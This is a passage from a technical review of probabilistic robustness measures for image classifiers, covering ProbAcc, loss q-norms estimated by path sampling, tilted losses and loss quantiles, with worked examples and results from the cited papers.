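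The average also takes much less computation to estimate. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per input was often enough, because the errors for individual inputs cancel over a large dataset. One perturbation per input is not enough to distinguish A from B, though, since both would get about 99% of answers right. A second round would show whether the same inputs fail again. To estimate ProbAcc, a tester needs enough random perturbations of each input to tell whether its failure probability is above or below ρ, and adding more inputs does not make up for too few perturbations per input.

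ProbAcc thus involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse, one over inputs and one over perturbations. A ProbAcc(0.01) of 79.17% means that a randomly chosen image has a 79.17% chance of being one on which at least 99% of perturbations are harmless. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which someone has proved that no perturbation causes an error, involves only the probability over inputs. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that certified accuracy is still a statement about randomly drawn inputs, although people usually regard it as deterministic.

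### Correct answers or unchanged answers

Webb and colleagues compare the network's prediction on a perturbed image with its prediction on the original, while Wang and colleagues and Robey and colleagues compare it with the true label. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" never changes its prediction, so its violation probability, as Webb and colleagues define it, is zero for every image. It also satisfies the condition of Mangal and colleagues for any k if its class probabilities are constant. But only a tenth of the test images show cats, so its average probabilistic robustness and its ProbAcc at any ρ below 1 are both 10%.

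Wang and colleagues switched to the true label for this reason. They distinguish three meanings of "adversarial example" in the literature. It can mean a perturbed image for which the network's answer differs from its answer on the original image, from the original's true label, or from the perturbed image's own true label. The third meaning is arguably the one people care about, but testers usually have no labels for perturbed images, so they use the original's label.

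Later papers sometimes mix these meanings. Zhao restates Wang and colleagues' average but replaces the true label with the network's own prediction, so the cat classifier again gets a perfect score. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines an adversarial example by the true label but describes probabilistic robustness as the chance that the prediction stays the same. PRBench has a similar mismatch between its formula and its explanation, but it is harmless because Zhang and colleagues score only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation, so an unchanged prediction is also a correct one.

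### The original image and zero tolerance

Even when predictions are compared with the true label, a misclassified image can count as robust. Under uniform sampling from a continuous neighborhood, the chance of drawing the original image is zero, so a mistake on that image has no effect on p. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two data points. A thin spike of the wrong class reaches one of the points, so the classifier gets that point wrong, but the spike fills so little of the neighborhood that the point still counts as robust.

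A trained network can be more accurate under random noise than on clean images. Robey and colleagues trained a network against a simple one-step attack and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. Its accuracy was 80.69% on clean images and 85.55% under random noise, so it must have been right on at least a quarter of the noisy copies of the images it got wrong without noise.

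Bungert and colleagues propose counting an input as a failure if the classifier gets the original wrong or if p exceeds ρ. They derive this from adversarial risk with the 0-1 loss, which is the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong plus the share that it gets right but that some perturbation can turn into an error. Their version relaxes only the second part. The modified score can never exceed clean accuracy, which seems a sensible minimum requirement for a robustness measure. A classifier would still pass if it were right on the original image but wrong on every nonzero perturbation smaller than ε/2.

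At ρ = 0, an input passes if r gives the set of errors probability zero, even if some errors exist. ProbAcc(0) can therefore be higher than adversarial accuracy but never lower, provided that r draws only from the neighborhood. For example, if r produces only changes in overall brightness, an error that requires changing pixels separately will not count at ρ = 0 or any other tolerance.

For images stored in whole brightness steps, ProbAcc(0) equals adversarial accuracy if r is uniform over the allowed perturbations. A radius of 8/255 allows 17 values for each colour channel of a pixel, or fewer near black or full brightness, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² perturbed versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Each has a positive probability, so a single misclassified version makes the input fail at ρ = 0. But a tiny tolerance can change the score completely. In the linear example with a margin of 5 standard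 deviations, every image had a local failure probability of about 3 in 10 million, so ProbAcc is 0% at ρ = 0 and 100% at ρ = one in a million.

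## Does ignoring a small fraction of perturbations remove the cost of robustness?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and for some learning problems it also needs far more training examples. Robey and colleagues argue that a positive tolerance ρ can avoid both problems, and they prove one result about each. The accuracy result depends on a property of high-dimensional balls, and the sample-size result depends on a specially built family of classifiers, so neither shows whether a positive tolerance avoids these problems in trained networks.

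### Two Gaussian classes

The first result concerns two classes whose inputs follow d-dimensional normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction. One class is centered at μ and the other at −μ, and m is the length of μ. The allowed perturbations form a Euclidean ball of radius ε, where ε is smaller than m, and are sampled uniformly from it. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can reach on clean inputs. If the classes are equally common, a flat boundary halfway between the centers reaches this error, which is Φ(−m), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

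If an input is on the correct side of a flat boundary, at distance s, a perturbation causes an error only if it moves the input more than s toward the boundary. These perturbations form a spherical cap, the piece that a plane at distance s from the center cuts off the ball. Let v_ρ be the distance at which the cap contains a fraction ρ of the ball. The input's local failure probability is then at most ρ exactly when s is at least v_ρ, whereas withstanding every perturbation requires a distance of ε.

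Requiring a margin of v_ρ raises the error just as much as moving each class center v_ρ closer to the boundary. For equally common classes and ρ up to 1/2, the best linear classifier therefore satisfies

$$1-\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Phi\big(-(m-v_\rho)\big)$$

At ρ = 1/2 the cap is half the ball, so v_ρ is zero and the formula gives the Bayes error. At ρ = 0, v_ρ equals ε and the formula gives the lowest adversarial risk.

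In high dimensions, almost all of the ball lies close to any plane through its center. A single coordinate of a random point in the ball is approximately normal with standard deviation ε/√d, which gives

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d}$$

For ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, this is 2.326ε/55.4, or about 0.042ε. The same factor of √d separates random noise from worst-case attack for any linear classifier. The table uses m = 2 and ε = 1, which give a Bayes error of 2.28%.

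| d | v_ρ at ρ = 0.01, as a share of ε | Inputs that fail at ρ = 0.01 | Excess over the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 13.2% | 10.9 points |
| 784 | 8.3% | 2.76% | 0.49 points |
| 3,072 | 4.2% | 2.51% | 0.24 points |
| 150,528 | 0.6% | 2.31% | 0.03 points |

When v_ρ is small, the excess is roughly v_ρ times the normal density at m, so it shrinks as 1/√d for any fixed positive ρ. At ρ = 0, the required margin is ε whatever the dimension, and the excess stays at 13.6 points. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition at ρ = 0 and find the same pattern for linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

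The jump exists only in the limit of infinite dimension. In any fixed dimension, v_ρ rises continuously to ε as ρ shrinks, but extremely slowly. In 3,072 dimensions, ρ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ for v_ρ to reach ε/2.

### A free benefit or an easy test

The "cost" in this result is the share of inputs that fail under perturbation minus the Bayes error, not a loss of clean accuracy. When the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier has the same boundary for every ρ, so even adversarial robustness (ρ = 0) doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The boundary moves only when one class is more common. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, with m and ε as before, clean error rises from 1.22% for the Bayes classifier to 1.92% for the best adversarially robust one. For the best classifier at ρ = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions, clean error stays at 1.22%.

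So the tolerance does preserve accuracy in this model, which supports the complaint of Robey and colleagues that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events.

The other reading is that the requirement has become almost empty. For a linear classifier, ProbAcc(0.01) at radius ε is exactly the adversarial accuracy at radius 0.042ε, and nobody would expect protection within such a small ball to require much sacrifice. Two inputs with opposite labels can lie only 0.084ε apart and both count as robust at radius ε, with a flat boundary midway between them. The formula gives the amount of radius lost for a given tolerance. This is a good trade if perturbations really are random, because the classifier gives up only protection that it would need less than 1% of the time, but if an attacker chooses them, the classifier has lost about 96% of the radius.

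The vanishing cost also depends on keeping m and ε fixed as the dimension grows. The usual neighborhood for images instead fixes how far each pixel value may move. For a boundary that weights all pixel values equally, the margin needed at ρ = 0.01 is then about 1.34 times the per-pixel radius, whatever the dimension d, so with m fixed the cost no longer shrinks as d grows. The worst-case margin grows as √d, so ignoring a fraction ρ of perturbations still greatly reduces the margin needed.

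Trained networks don't follow the Gaussian model closely. When Bungert and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with Robey and colleagues' method, clean accuracy was 90.74% at ρ = 0.5 but only 81.73% at ρ = 0.01, possibly because the algorithm works poorly when ρ is small.

### Training examples

The second result concerns sample complexity, which here means the number of training examples needed before the lowest risk on the training set is reliably close to the lowest true risk. Robey and colleagues prove that for any threshold ρ₀ below 1/2, there is a family of classifiers whose sample complexity is a constant at every tolerance ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀, as in standard training, but is proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) at ρ = 0.

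For ρ₀ = 0.01, the proof uses eight center points with separate neighborhoods and 256 classifiers, one for each string of eight bits. Every classifier outputs "class 1" everywhere except on a few small patches. It has a patch near a given center exactly when the corresponding bit is 1, and each patch takes up at most an eighth of 1% of the neighborhood. At zero tolerance, a single patch is enough for failure, so each classifier fails on a different set of centers, and a learner needs enough examples to tell the classifiers apart. At a tolerance of 1%, the patches of any one classifier are too small to cause failure, so all 256 classifiers have the same loss on every input. The learner then needs fewer examples because it doesn't have to tell the classifiers apart.

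Robey and colleagues fix the threshold first and then build a family for it, so their result shows that such a family exists but implies nothing about networks of a given architecture. They call the reduction exponential, but the rates they prove differ only by a factor of log₂(1/ρ₀), which is about 20 when the threshold ρ₀ is one in a million. Smaller patches would allow more centers and a larger gap between the rates.

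The same tolerance can be useless for a different family of classifiers. The VC dimension of a family of two-class classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A proper learner must return a classifier from the family, as ordinary training does when it returns a network of the chosen architecture. In standard learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a proper learner with enough data gets as close as desired to the family's best classifier. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that this guarantee fails for adversarial risk.

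Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that proper learning can also fail for ProbAcc. For every 0 ≤ ρ < 1, they construct a family with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, using perturbations sampled uniformly from ordinary balls.

Their construction also uses small patches, but it adds a shared region near each center where every classifier is wrong. This region has mass exactly ρ, which puts every classifier at the limit, so one more patch of any size makes it fail. For any number of training examples, they find a family of classifiers and a data distribution where one classifier in the family never fails, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning one that fails on more than an eighth of inputs.

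The trouble comes from the hard threshold. At ρ = 1%, an input with a local failure probability p of 1% passes and one with 1.01% fails. Raman and colleagues consider losses that change gradually with p instead. One is p itself, whose average is the random-noise risk. A stricter one is the ramp

$$\min\!\left(\frac{p}{\rho},\,1\right)$$

At ρ = 1%, the ramp loss is 0.5 when p is 0.5% and 1 when p is 1% or more. A tiny extra patch changes this loss only slightly, so the counterexample no longer works. Raman and colleagues prove that if a loss has a bounded slope in p, minimizing it on the training set is enough to learn any family with finite VC dimension, whatever the sampling distribution. Their bound on the number of examples grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by ρ², so reducing the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by about 100.

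One can also keep the hard threshold and change the comparison. A learner that trains at a tolerance of 1% can get a ProbAcc(0.02) close to or above the family's best ProbAcc(0.01). The bound again depends on an inverse square, here that of the gap between the two tolerances. Similarly, a learner that minimizes adversarial risk on the training set gets a ProbAcc(ρ) at least about as high as the family's best adversarial accuracy, for any sampling distribution. That guarantee assumes exact minimization, which attack-based training only approximates, and it is weak if the best adversarial accuracy is low.

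These results rule out the general claim that tolerating a few errors makes robust learning as easy as standard learning. They don't predict how many photographs a particular network needs, because they have to hold for every data distribution, including contrived ones.

### The penalty on the decision boundary

Bungert and colleagues study how the tolerance affects the decision boundary. Their modified loss always counts a misclassified input as a failure. Like adversarial risk, it equals the clean error plus a share of the correctly classified inputs near the boundary. In both cases, they call this share a perimeter, and it acts like a penalty on the size of the boundary.

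For a smooth boundary, as the neighborhood shrinks, the penalty divided by ε approaches a constant times the area of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there. The constant is 1 for adversarial training. For the hard threshold with uniform sampling from a ball, it is v_ρ/ε, where v_ρ is the cap distance from the Gaussian calculation. The result doesn't require normally distributed data because any smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales.

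Bungert and colleagues conclude that for small neighborhoods their perimeters have the same regularization effect as adversarial training. The penalty does have the same form, but at ρ = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions it is only 4.2% as strong. The hard threshold's constant is zero when ρ is 1/2 or more, so there is no penalty. The ramp's constant is always positive and is about 0.048 at ρ = 0.01.

They prove this limit for a fixed boundary and leave open whether the best classifiers also converge. They cite a 2024 paper by Morris and Murray on a related question. An earlier result showed that optimal adversarially robust classifiers approach optimal standard ones as the neighborhood shrinks, and Morris and Murray extend this result to the probabilistic setting.

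Another difficulty with the hard threshold is that nobody had proved in general that a best classifier exists. Suppose two inputs of opposite classes have overlapping neighborhoods, and ρ is 90% of the share of each neighborhood that lies in the overlap. Any boundary that gives each class between 40% and 60% of the overlap lets both inputs pass. So the boundary can cut the overlap into ever finer stripes, which approach an even mixture of the two classes instead of a classifier. With the ramp, Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier always exists. They also show that the ramp equals the CVaR of the 0-1 loss, the tail average that Robey and colleagues use for training.

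The same example shows a benefit of the tolerance. Adversarial training cannot make a classifier robust at both inputs, because no classifier can assign a point in the overlap to both classes.

### Does the tolerance connect standard and adversarial training?

Bungert and colleagues use the ramp to study very small and very large tolerances, allowing any classifier. As ρ approaches zero, the lowest achievable risk under both the original and the modified loss approaches the lowest adversarial risk. The classifiers that achieve it may still be very different.

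Their example has three inputs on a line. A and B belong to the first class and make up 40% and 20% of the data, and C belongs to the second class and makes up the other 40%. A and B are less than ε apart, and C's neighborhood overlaps B's but not A's. The lowest possible adversarial risk is 20%, which a classifier reaches by leaving only B vulnerable to attack. A second classifier assigns all of C's neighborhood and the single point B to the second class. Uniform sampling around A has zero probability of hitting B, so the probabilistic risk at zero tolerance is still 20%, the best possible. But an attacker can move A onto B, which raises the adversarial risk to 60%.

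Bungert and colleagues suggest a sampling distribution that solves this problem. It draws half the perturbed inputs uniformly from the neighborhood and half from the actual data inside it. Photographs rarely have another photograph that close, so in practice about half the draws would be the original image. If the model misclassified the original, the failure probability would be at least 50%, and the image could not pass at any tolerance below that. The change would therefore also stop misclassified inputs from counting as robust, without changing the loss.

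The two losses differ at the lenient end, where ρ is 1 or more. At ρ = 1, the original ramp gives the random-noise risk. Larger values only divide that risk by a constant, so it shrinks toward zero while the best classifier stays the same. No value of ρ gives the clean error, so Bungert and colleagues conclude that the original method does not interpolate between standard and adversarial training, contrary to earlier claims. It does connect random-noise risk with adversarial risk, at least in the lowest achievable value. The modified loss at ρ = 1 is the clean error plus the failure probability averaged over all inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. As ρ grows beyond 1, where it is no longer a probability, the second term shrinks toward zero and leaves only the clean error.

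This difference doesn't appear in the Gaussian example because the decision boundary is flat. With a flat boundary, an input's failure probability is above 1/2 exactly when the classifier misclassifies the clean input, so the hard threshold at ρ = 1/2 gives the clean error.

Bungert and colleagues tested whether misclassified but "robust" inputs occur in practice by training CIFAR-10 networks with both losses at ρ = 0.01 and drawing 100 perturbed copies of every image that a network got wrong. For the vast majority of these images, the network also got all 100 copies wrong. For a few, it got most of the copies right, and the modified loss did not clearly reduce the number of such images. They attribute this to the use of small random samples instead of exact averages during training. Their guarantee also does not apply to this experiment, because it covers only exact minimizers at zero tolerance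 with no restriction on the classifier.

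## How do q-norms of the loss move from the average to the worst case?

ProbAcc only counts wrong answers, so a barely wrong answer and a confidently wrong one affect it equally. Rice and colleagues proposed a measure that also depends on how large the loss gets. For each input, they raise the loss to a power q, average it over sampled perturbations and take the q-th root:

$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

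A classifier's score is the average of this q-norm over the test inputs, and lower is better. The power q is unrelated to the norm that defines the neighborhood, so the measure works with any neighborhood.

At q = 1, the norm is the mean loss. Higher values of q give more weight to large losses. In the running example, the loss is 0.1 for 99% of perturbations, 2 for 0.9%, and 10 for 0.1%. At q = 2, the norm is √(0.99 × 0.1² + 0.009 × 2² + 0.001 × 10²) = √0.1459 = 0.38.

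| q | q-norm of the loss | Share of the average of ℓ^q that comes from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 10 | 5.0 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 9.3 | practically all |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | practically all |

The norm never falls as q rises, and it approaches the essential supremum M, which is 10 here. The norm cannot exceed M, because the loss exceeds M only with probability zero. But for any level below M, such as 0.999M, the loss exceeds that level on a region of positive probability m. The norm is therefore at least 0.999M × m^(1/q), and m^(1/q) approaches 1 as q grows.

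Rice and colleagues require the loss to be smooth when they equate the q-norm's limit, as q goes to infinity, with the adversarial loss. Continuity is enough if the sampling distribution covers the whole neighborhood, because the essential supremum then equals the supremum. The 0-1 loss is not continuous, and an error at a single isolated point does not change its q-norm.

A finite q also gives a usable result when the noise is unbounded. For example, if the loss is the absolute value of one normally distributed coordinate, measured in standard deviations, its maximum is infinite, but its q-norm is 2.0 at q = 10 and 6.1 at q = 100.

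### What a value of q means

Suppose that the loss is M on a region with probability m and zero elsewhere. The average of ℓ^q is then m·M^q, so

$$\|\ell\|_q=M\,m^{1/q}$$

The norm reaches half of M when m^(1/q) = 1/2, which means that q = log₂(1/m).

| Probability of the high-loss region | q at which the norm is half of M |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 |
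| 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 644 |

The last row covers the perturbations in a 3,072-dimensional ball that move an input toward a flat boundary by at least half the ball's radius. This is the region that mattered for the two Gaussian classes.

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes it hard to choose or interpret. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. The formula partly answers it, because q determines how much larger a loss must be to make up for being rarer. At q = 10, doubling the loss in a region exactly offsets making the region 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely. Someone who wants failures on one perturbation in a thousand to count at about half their size can therefore choose q = 10. This choice doesn't set a sharp cutoff, though, since a region with a probability of one in a billion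 still counts at 13% of its loss.

The rest of the objection stands, because a q-norm doesn't determine how often the classifier fails. An input with a loss of 10 on 0.1% of perturbations and zero on the rest has a norm of 5.0 at q = 10, and so does an input with a constant loss of 5.0. With ten classes, a loss of 5.0 guarantees a wrong answer, so the local failure probability is 0.1% for the first input and 100% for the second. The norm does give an upper bound on the failure rate, since by Markov's inequality the probability that the loss is at least a is no more than (‖ℓ‖_q / a)^q. In the running example, the bound at q = 10 for a loss of 10 is 0.1%, which is the true figure, but the bound for a loss of 2 is above 100% and so gives no information. At q = 2, the bound for a loss of 2 is 3.6%, while the true figure is 1%. Calculating these bounds requires the norm for each input, and papers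 usually publish only the average.

With the 0-1 loss, all errors have the same size, so the norm for an input with local failure probability p is p^(1/q). This only rescales p for a single input, but the average over inputs depends on how the errors are spread. Classifier A, which is wrong on 1% of the perturbations of every input, and classifier B, which is wrong on every perturbation of 1% of inputs, both score 0.01 at q = 1. A's score rises to 0.1 at q = 2 and 0.63 at q = 10, while B's stays at 0.01. B therefore scores better at every q above 1, whereas A scores better on ProbAcc once ρ reaches 1%. As q grows, the average approaches the share of inputs with any positive failure probability, which is 1 − ProbAcc(0).

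A high q also weakens the guarantees from learning theory. Raman and colleagues' theorem about losses that change gradually with p requires a bounded slope, but p^(1/q) is infinitely steep at p = 0 for every q above 1. A gentler curve can replace the steep part, but at q = 10, any replacement within 0.1 of the original must still reach a slope of about 76,000. Their bound on the number of training examples grows at least as the square of the slope, so it would be billions of times the bound at q = 1.

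### Why random draws are not enough

The obvious way to estimate a q-norm is to draw random perturbations and put their losses into the formula. The estimate cannot exceed the largest loss drawn, and it approaches that loss as q rises. In the running example, 500 draws have a 61% chance of missing every perturbation with a loss of 10, in which case the estimate stays below 2 for any q.

Rice and colleagues saw this with a standard CIFAR-10 network. From 500 draws per image, they estimated norms of 0.453, 0.787, 1.153 and 1.216 at q = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With that many draws, the estimate at q = 1,000 must be within 0.7% of the largest sampled loss, so raising q further could hardly change it. All four estimates are far below the loss of 18.142 that PGD found.

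Their alternative draws perturbations from a sequence of distributions that gradually favor high losses. For an exponent t between 0 and q, the probability density of a perturbation is proportional to

$$p_t(\delta)\ \propto\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y)^t\,r(\delta)$$

At t = 0, this is the original sampling distribution. Raising t is a form of annealing, which gradually changes a distribution that is easy to sample into one with narrow peaks. In the running example, the worst 0.1% of perturbations make up 7.9% of the samples at t = 1 and 69% at t = 2, the same shares as in the first table. By t = 5, they make up 99.7%.

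Path sampling, which physicists call thermodynamic integration, turns these samples into an estimate of the norm. Let z(t) be the average of ℓ^t over the original sampling distribution, so that z(0) = 1 and the q-norm is z(q)^(1/q). The slope of ln z(t) is the average of ln ℓ under the density p_t. Adding up the slope from 0 to q gives ln z(q), and dividing by q gives

$$\ln\|\ell\|_q=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\ln \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]\,dt$$

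So the logarithm of the norm is an average of log-losses over all exponents between 0 and q. Rice and colleagues take m evenly spaced exponents, draw one perturbation at each and average the m log-losses. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the losses:

$$\hat Z=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x+\delta_i),y)\Big)^{1/m}$$

The geometric mean is another reason to use a loss like cross-entropy, because with the 0-1 loss, a single correct answer among the samples would make the product zero.

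### Sampling with gradients

The method requires samples from p_t, which Markov chain Monte Carlo draws using a random walk whose positions follow p_t in the long run. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version that uses the slope of the loss to reach high-loss regions faster than an undirected walk.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the perturbation as the position of a particle whose potential energy is the negative logarithm of the density, so perturbations with a high loss have low energy and attract the particle. Each round starts with a random momentum and runs for L cycles. In each cycle, the algorithm changes the momentum by half a step in the direction that raises t·ln ℓ, moves the perturbation by a full step, and changes the momentum by another half step. After the last cycle, it computes the change in total energy over the round, ΔH. It accepts the new perturbation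 with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)) and otherwise keeps the old one. This accept-or-reject step corrects for the errors of taking finite steps.

A step can also take the perturbation out of the neighborhood. If a pixel change δ exceeds ε, the algorithm replaces it with 2ε − δ and reverses that pixel's momentum, as if the particle had bounced off a wall. It does the same at −ε and repeats the check until every pixel is within bounds. PGD would instead move the pixel to the boundary, which would distort the distribution of samples.

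Rice and colleagues use Metropolis–Hastings sampling for changes that have no usable gradient, such as rotations and crops. The sampler proposes a random change, then accepts or rejects it. If the sampling distribution is uniform and the proposals are symmetric, it accepts the change with probability min(1, (new loss / old loss)^t). It therefore accepts every increase in loss, and accepts fewer decreases as t rises.

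For CIFAR-10, the paper uses 50 exponents with 10 steps each, or 500 steps per image, and treats a higher estimate as more accurate. That is reasonable here because random draws usually miss the largest losses, but the sampler's estimate can also be too low. With only 10 steps at each exponent, the walk may lag behind its target distribution. The spacing of the exponents adds a smaller error. In the running example at q = 100, even perfect sampling at 50 exponents would give about 9.0 instead of 9.3, because the first few exponents have too much weight.

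### What Rice and colleagues measured

In 2021, Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise of radius 0.03. The last column is the average loss under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starting points.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
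| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The best network depends on q. Training on noise gives the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and adversarial training gives the lowest from q = 100 on. The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1 but already beats the standard one at q = 10. A region of probability m counts at half its loss when q = log₂(1/m), so m is about 1 in 1,000 at q = 10 and about 1 in 10³⁰ at q = 100. The noise-trained network therefore still leads at q = 10, a fairly demanding setting, but has clearly lost its lead by q = 100, where the norm is sensitive to regions that random noise would never hit in practice.

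These comparisons use loss rather than accuracy. A mean loss of 0.733 corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% for the correct class, and cross-entropy penalizes that low confidence even when the answer is right. The adversarially trained network's loss varies remarkably little, rising by only 0.063 between q = 1 and q = 1,000. For this network, 500 random draws and path sampling both gave 0.743 at q = 100.

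Even at q = 1,000, the norm remains far below the worst-case loss. It is 28% of the PGD loss for the standard network, 22% for the noise-trained one and 56% for the adversarially trained one. The true shares of the worst-case loss may be lower, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation, or higher, if the sampler underestimates the norm.

A gap of this size can arise even with a perfect sampler. The earlier linear classifier with equal weights shows this if its loss is zero when the score rises and grows in proportion as the score falls, up to M at the worst perturbation. With 3,072 input values, the exact q-norm is 0.4% of M at q = 1, 1.9% at q = 10, 6.3% at q = 100 and 20% at q = 1,000. Reaching half of M would take a q of about 8,000. For a 784-pixel image, the norm at q = 1,000 is 37% of M. On MNIST, whose images have that size, Rice and colleagues measured a norm of 4.456 for a standard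 network, which is 38% of its loss of 11.649 under PGD. For a noise-trained network, the share was 29%. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the loss of a real network is not proportional to anything so simple. Still, it suggests that high dimension accounts for much of the gap, and that a q that suits small images may not suit large ones.

### Training on the norm

Robey and colleagues also object that the q-norm takes too much computation to use during training. Rice and colleagues trained with it on MNIST by cutting the path sampler to 25 exponents with two steps each, and compared the result with training on 50 random draws. When they trained with q = 1,000, path sampling gave a lower norm at q = 1,000 (0.684 versus 1.268 for random draws) and a lower PGD loss (1.646 versus 3.488). When they trained with q = 10, random draws gave the lower norm at q = 10 (0.058 versus 0.075 for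 path sampling).

Ordinary adversarial training had much lower losses near the worst case, with 0.187 at q = 1,000 and 0.270 under PGD. The network trained by path sampling at q = 1,000 had a lower loss at q = 1, by 0.024 to 0.039, and a slightly lower loss at q = 10. An intermediate measure should produce this sort of compromise, though the dataset was an easy one. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found training difficult because it needed so many samples, and they left open how best to estimate the norm during training.

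### The exponentially tilted loss

A closely related measure puts the loss in an exponent instead of raising it to a power:

$$R_t=\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[e^{t\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)}\big]$$

This is the soft maximum, or tilted loss. Like the q-norm, it rises from the mean loss to the essential supremum as t increases. In the running example, it is 0.136 at t = 0.1, 3.14 at t = 1 and 9.31 at t = 10. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to give some training examples more influence than others. Robey and colleagues discuss the version above, which weights the perturbations of one input and then averages over inputs.

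The q-norm and the tilted loss differ only by a logarithm: ln‖ℓ‖_q is the tilted loss of ln ℓ at t = q. As a result, the q-norm multiplies the loss of a rare region by m^(1/q), while the tilted loss subtracts from it. If the region dominates the average, the tilted loss is about

$$R_t\approx M-\frac{\ln(1/m)}{t}$$

At t = 1, a loss of 10 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as about 10 − 6.9 = 3.1. The effect of t, unlike that of q, depends on the scale of the loss. If every loss in the running example doubles, the q-norm doubles at every q, but the tilted loss at t = 1 rises from 3.14 to 13.1. A value of t that suits one loss function may therefore be far too strict for another.

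For cross-entropy, e^ℓ = 1/p, where p now stands for the probability of the correct class. The mean loss is then the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of p, and the tilted loss at t = 1 is the negative logarithm of its harmonic mean, which low values pull down more strongly. In the running example, the geometric mean is 88% and the harmonic mean is 4.3%.

Another interpretation comes from economics and decision theory, where the formula is known as entropic risk. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) cites a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson for it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives an equivalent form, which for perturbations becomes

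$$R_t=\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}[\ell]-\frac{1}{t}D(Q\,|\,r)\Big\}$$

Here an adversary replaces the sampling distribution r with any other distribution Q, but incurs a penalty for the change. D is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from r, and 1/t is the penalty per unit of relative entropy. In the running example at t = 1, the adversary's best choice puts 95% of the probability on the perturbations with a loss of 10. This raises the mean loss to 9.51, and subtracting the penalty of 6.37 leaves 3.14. So t has a meaning, contrary to what the objection of Robey and colleagues might suggest, but few people could say what penalty per unit fits their application.

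*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) gives a one-dimensional example in which the worst perturbation is at one end of an interval. The adversary's distribution is almost uniform when the penalty is high and concentrates near the worst point when it is low, although every other point keeps a tiny positive density.

Robey and colleagues also object that the gradient of the tilted loss becomes unstable at large t when training deep networks. The gradient is a weighted average over perturbations, with each weight proportional to e^(tℓ). At t = 10, a perturbation with a loss of 3 has about 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 2. The update therefore depends almost entirely on one perturbation and can change abruptly when another has a higher loss. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that the maximum curvature of the tilted loss is finite for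 every finite t but grows in proportion to t when t is large, so an optimizer must take smaller steps. Their theorem does not cover deep networks, but it is consistent with the instability.

A very small t gives approximately the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance of the loss. This approximation can fail quickly as t grows if the loss has rare large values. In the running example, it gives 0.133 at t = 0.1, close to the exact 0.136, but at t = 1 it gives 0.19 instead of 3.14.

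In *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024) apply the tilted loss to perturbations of a network's parameters instead of its inputs. They extend sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose worst neighbors still have a low loss, because such solutions often do better on new data. They replace the worst neighbor's loss with a tilted average over the neighbors. Like Rice and colleagues, they use a sampler inspired by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, since random draws rarely find the neighbors with a high loss. On a range of image and text tasks, their networks had better test performance than networks trained with the worst-case method or standard training. They also prove that their bound on the error on new data is tightest at some finite, positive t.

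## What do quantiles and tail averages of the loss add?

The powers q and t control how much a rare loss counts, but neither corresponds to a fixed share of the perturbations. Loss quantiles and tail averages apply the tolerance ρ from ProbAcc to the size of the loss. Both come from finance, where they describe how much a portfolio could lose in a bad period.

### The loss quantile

The loss quantile at tail mass ρ is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ:

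$$\mathrm{VaR}_\rho=\inf\big\{u:\ \Pr_{\delta\sim r}[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)>u]\le\rho\big\}$$

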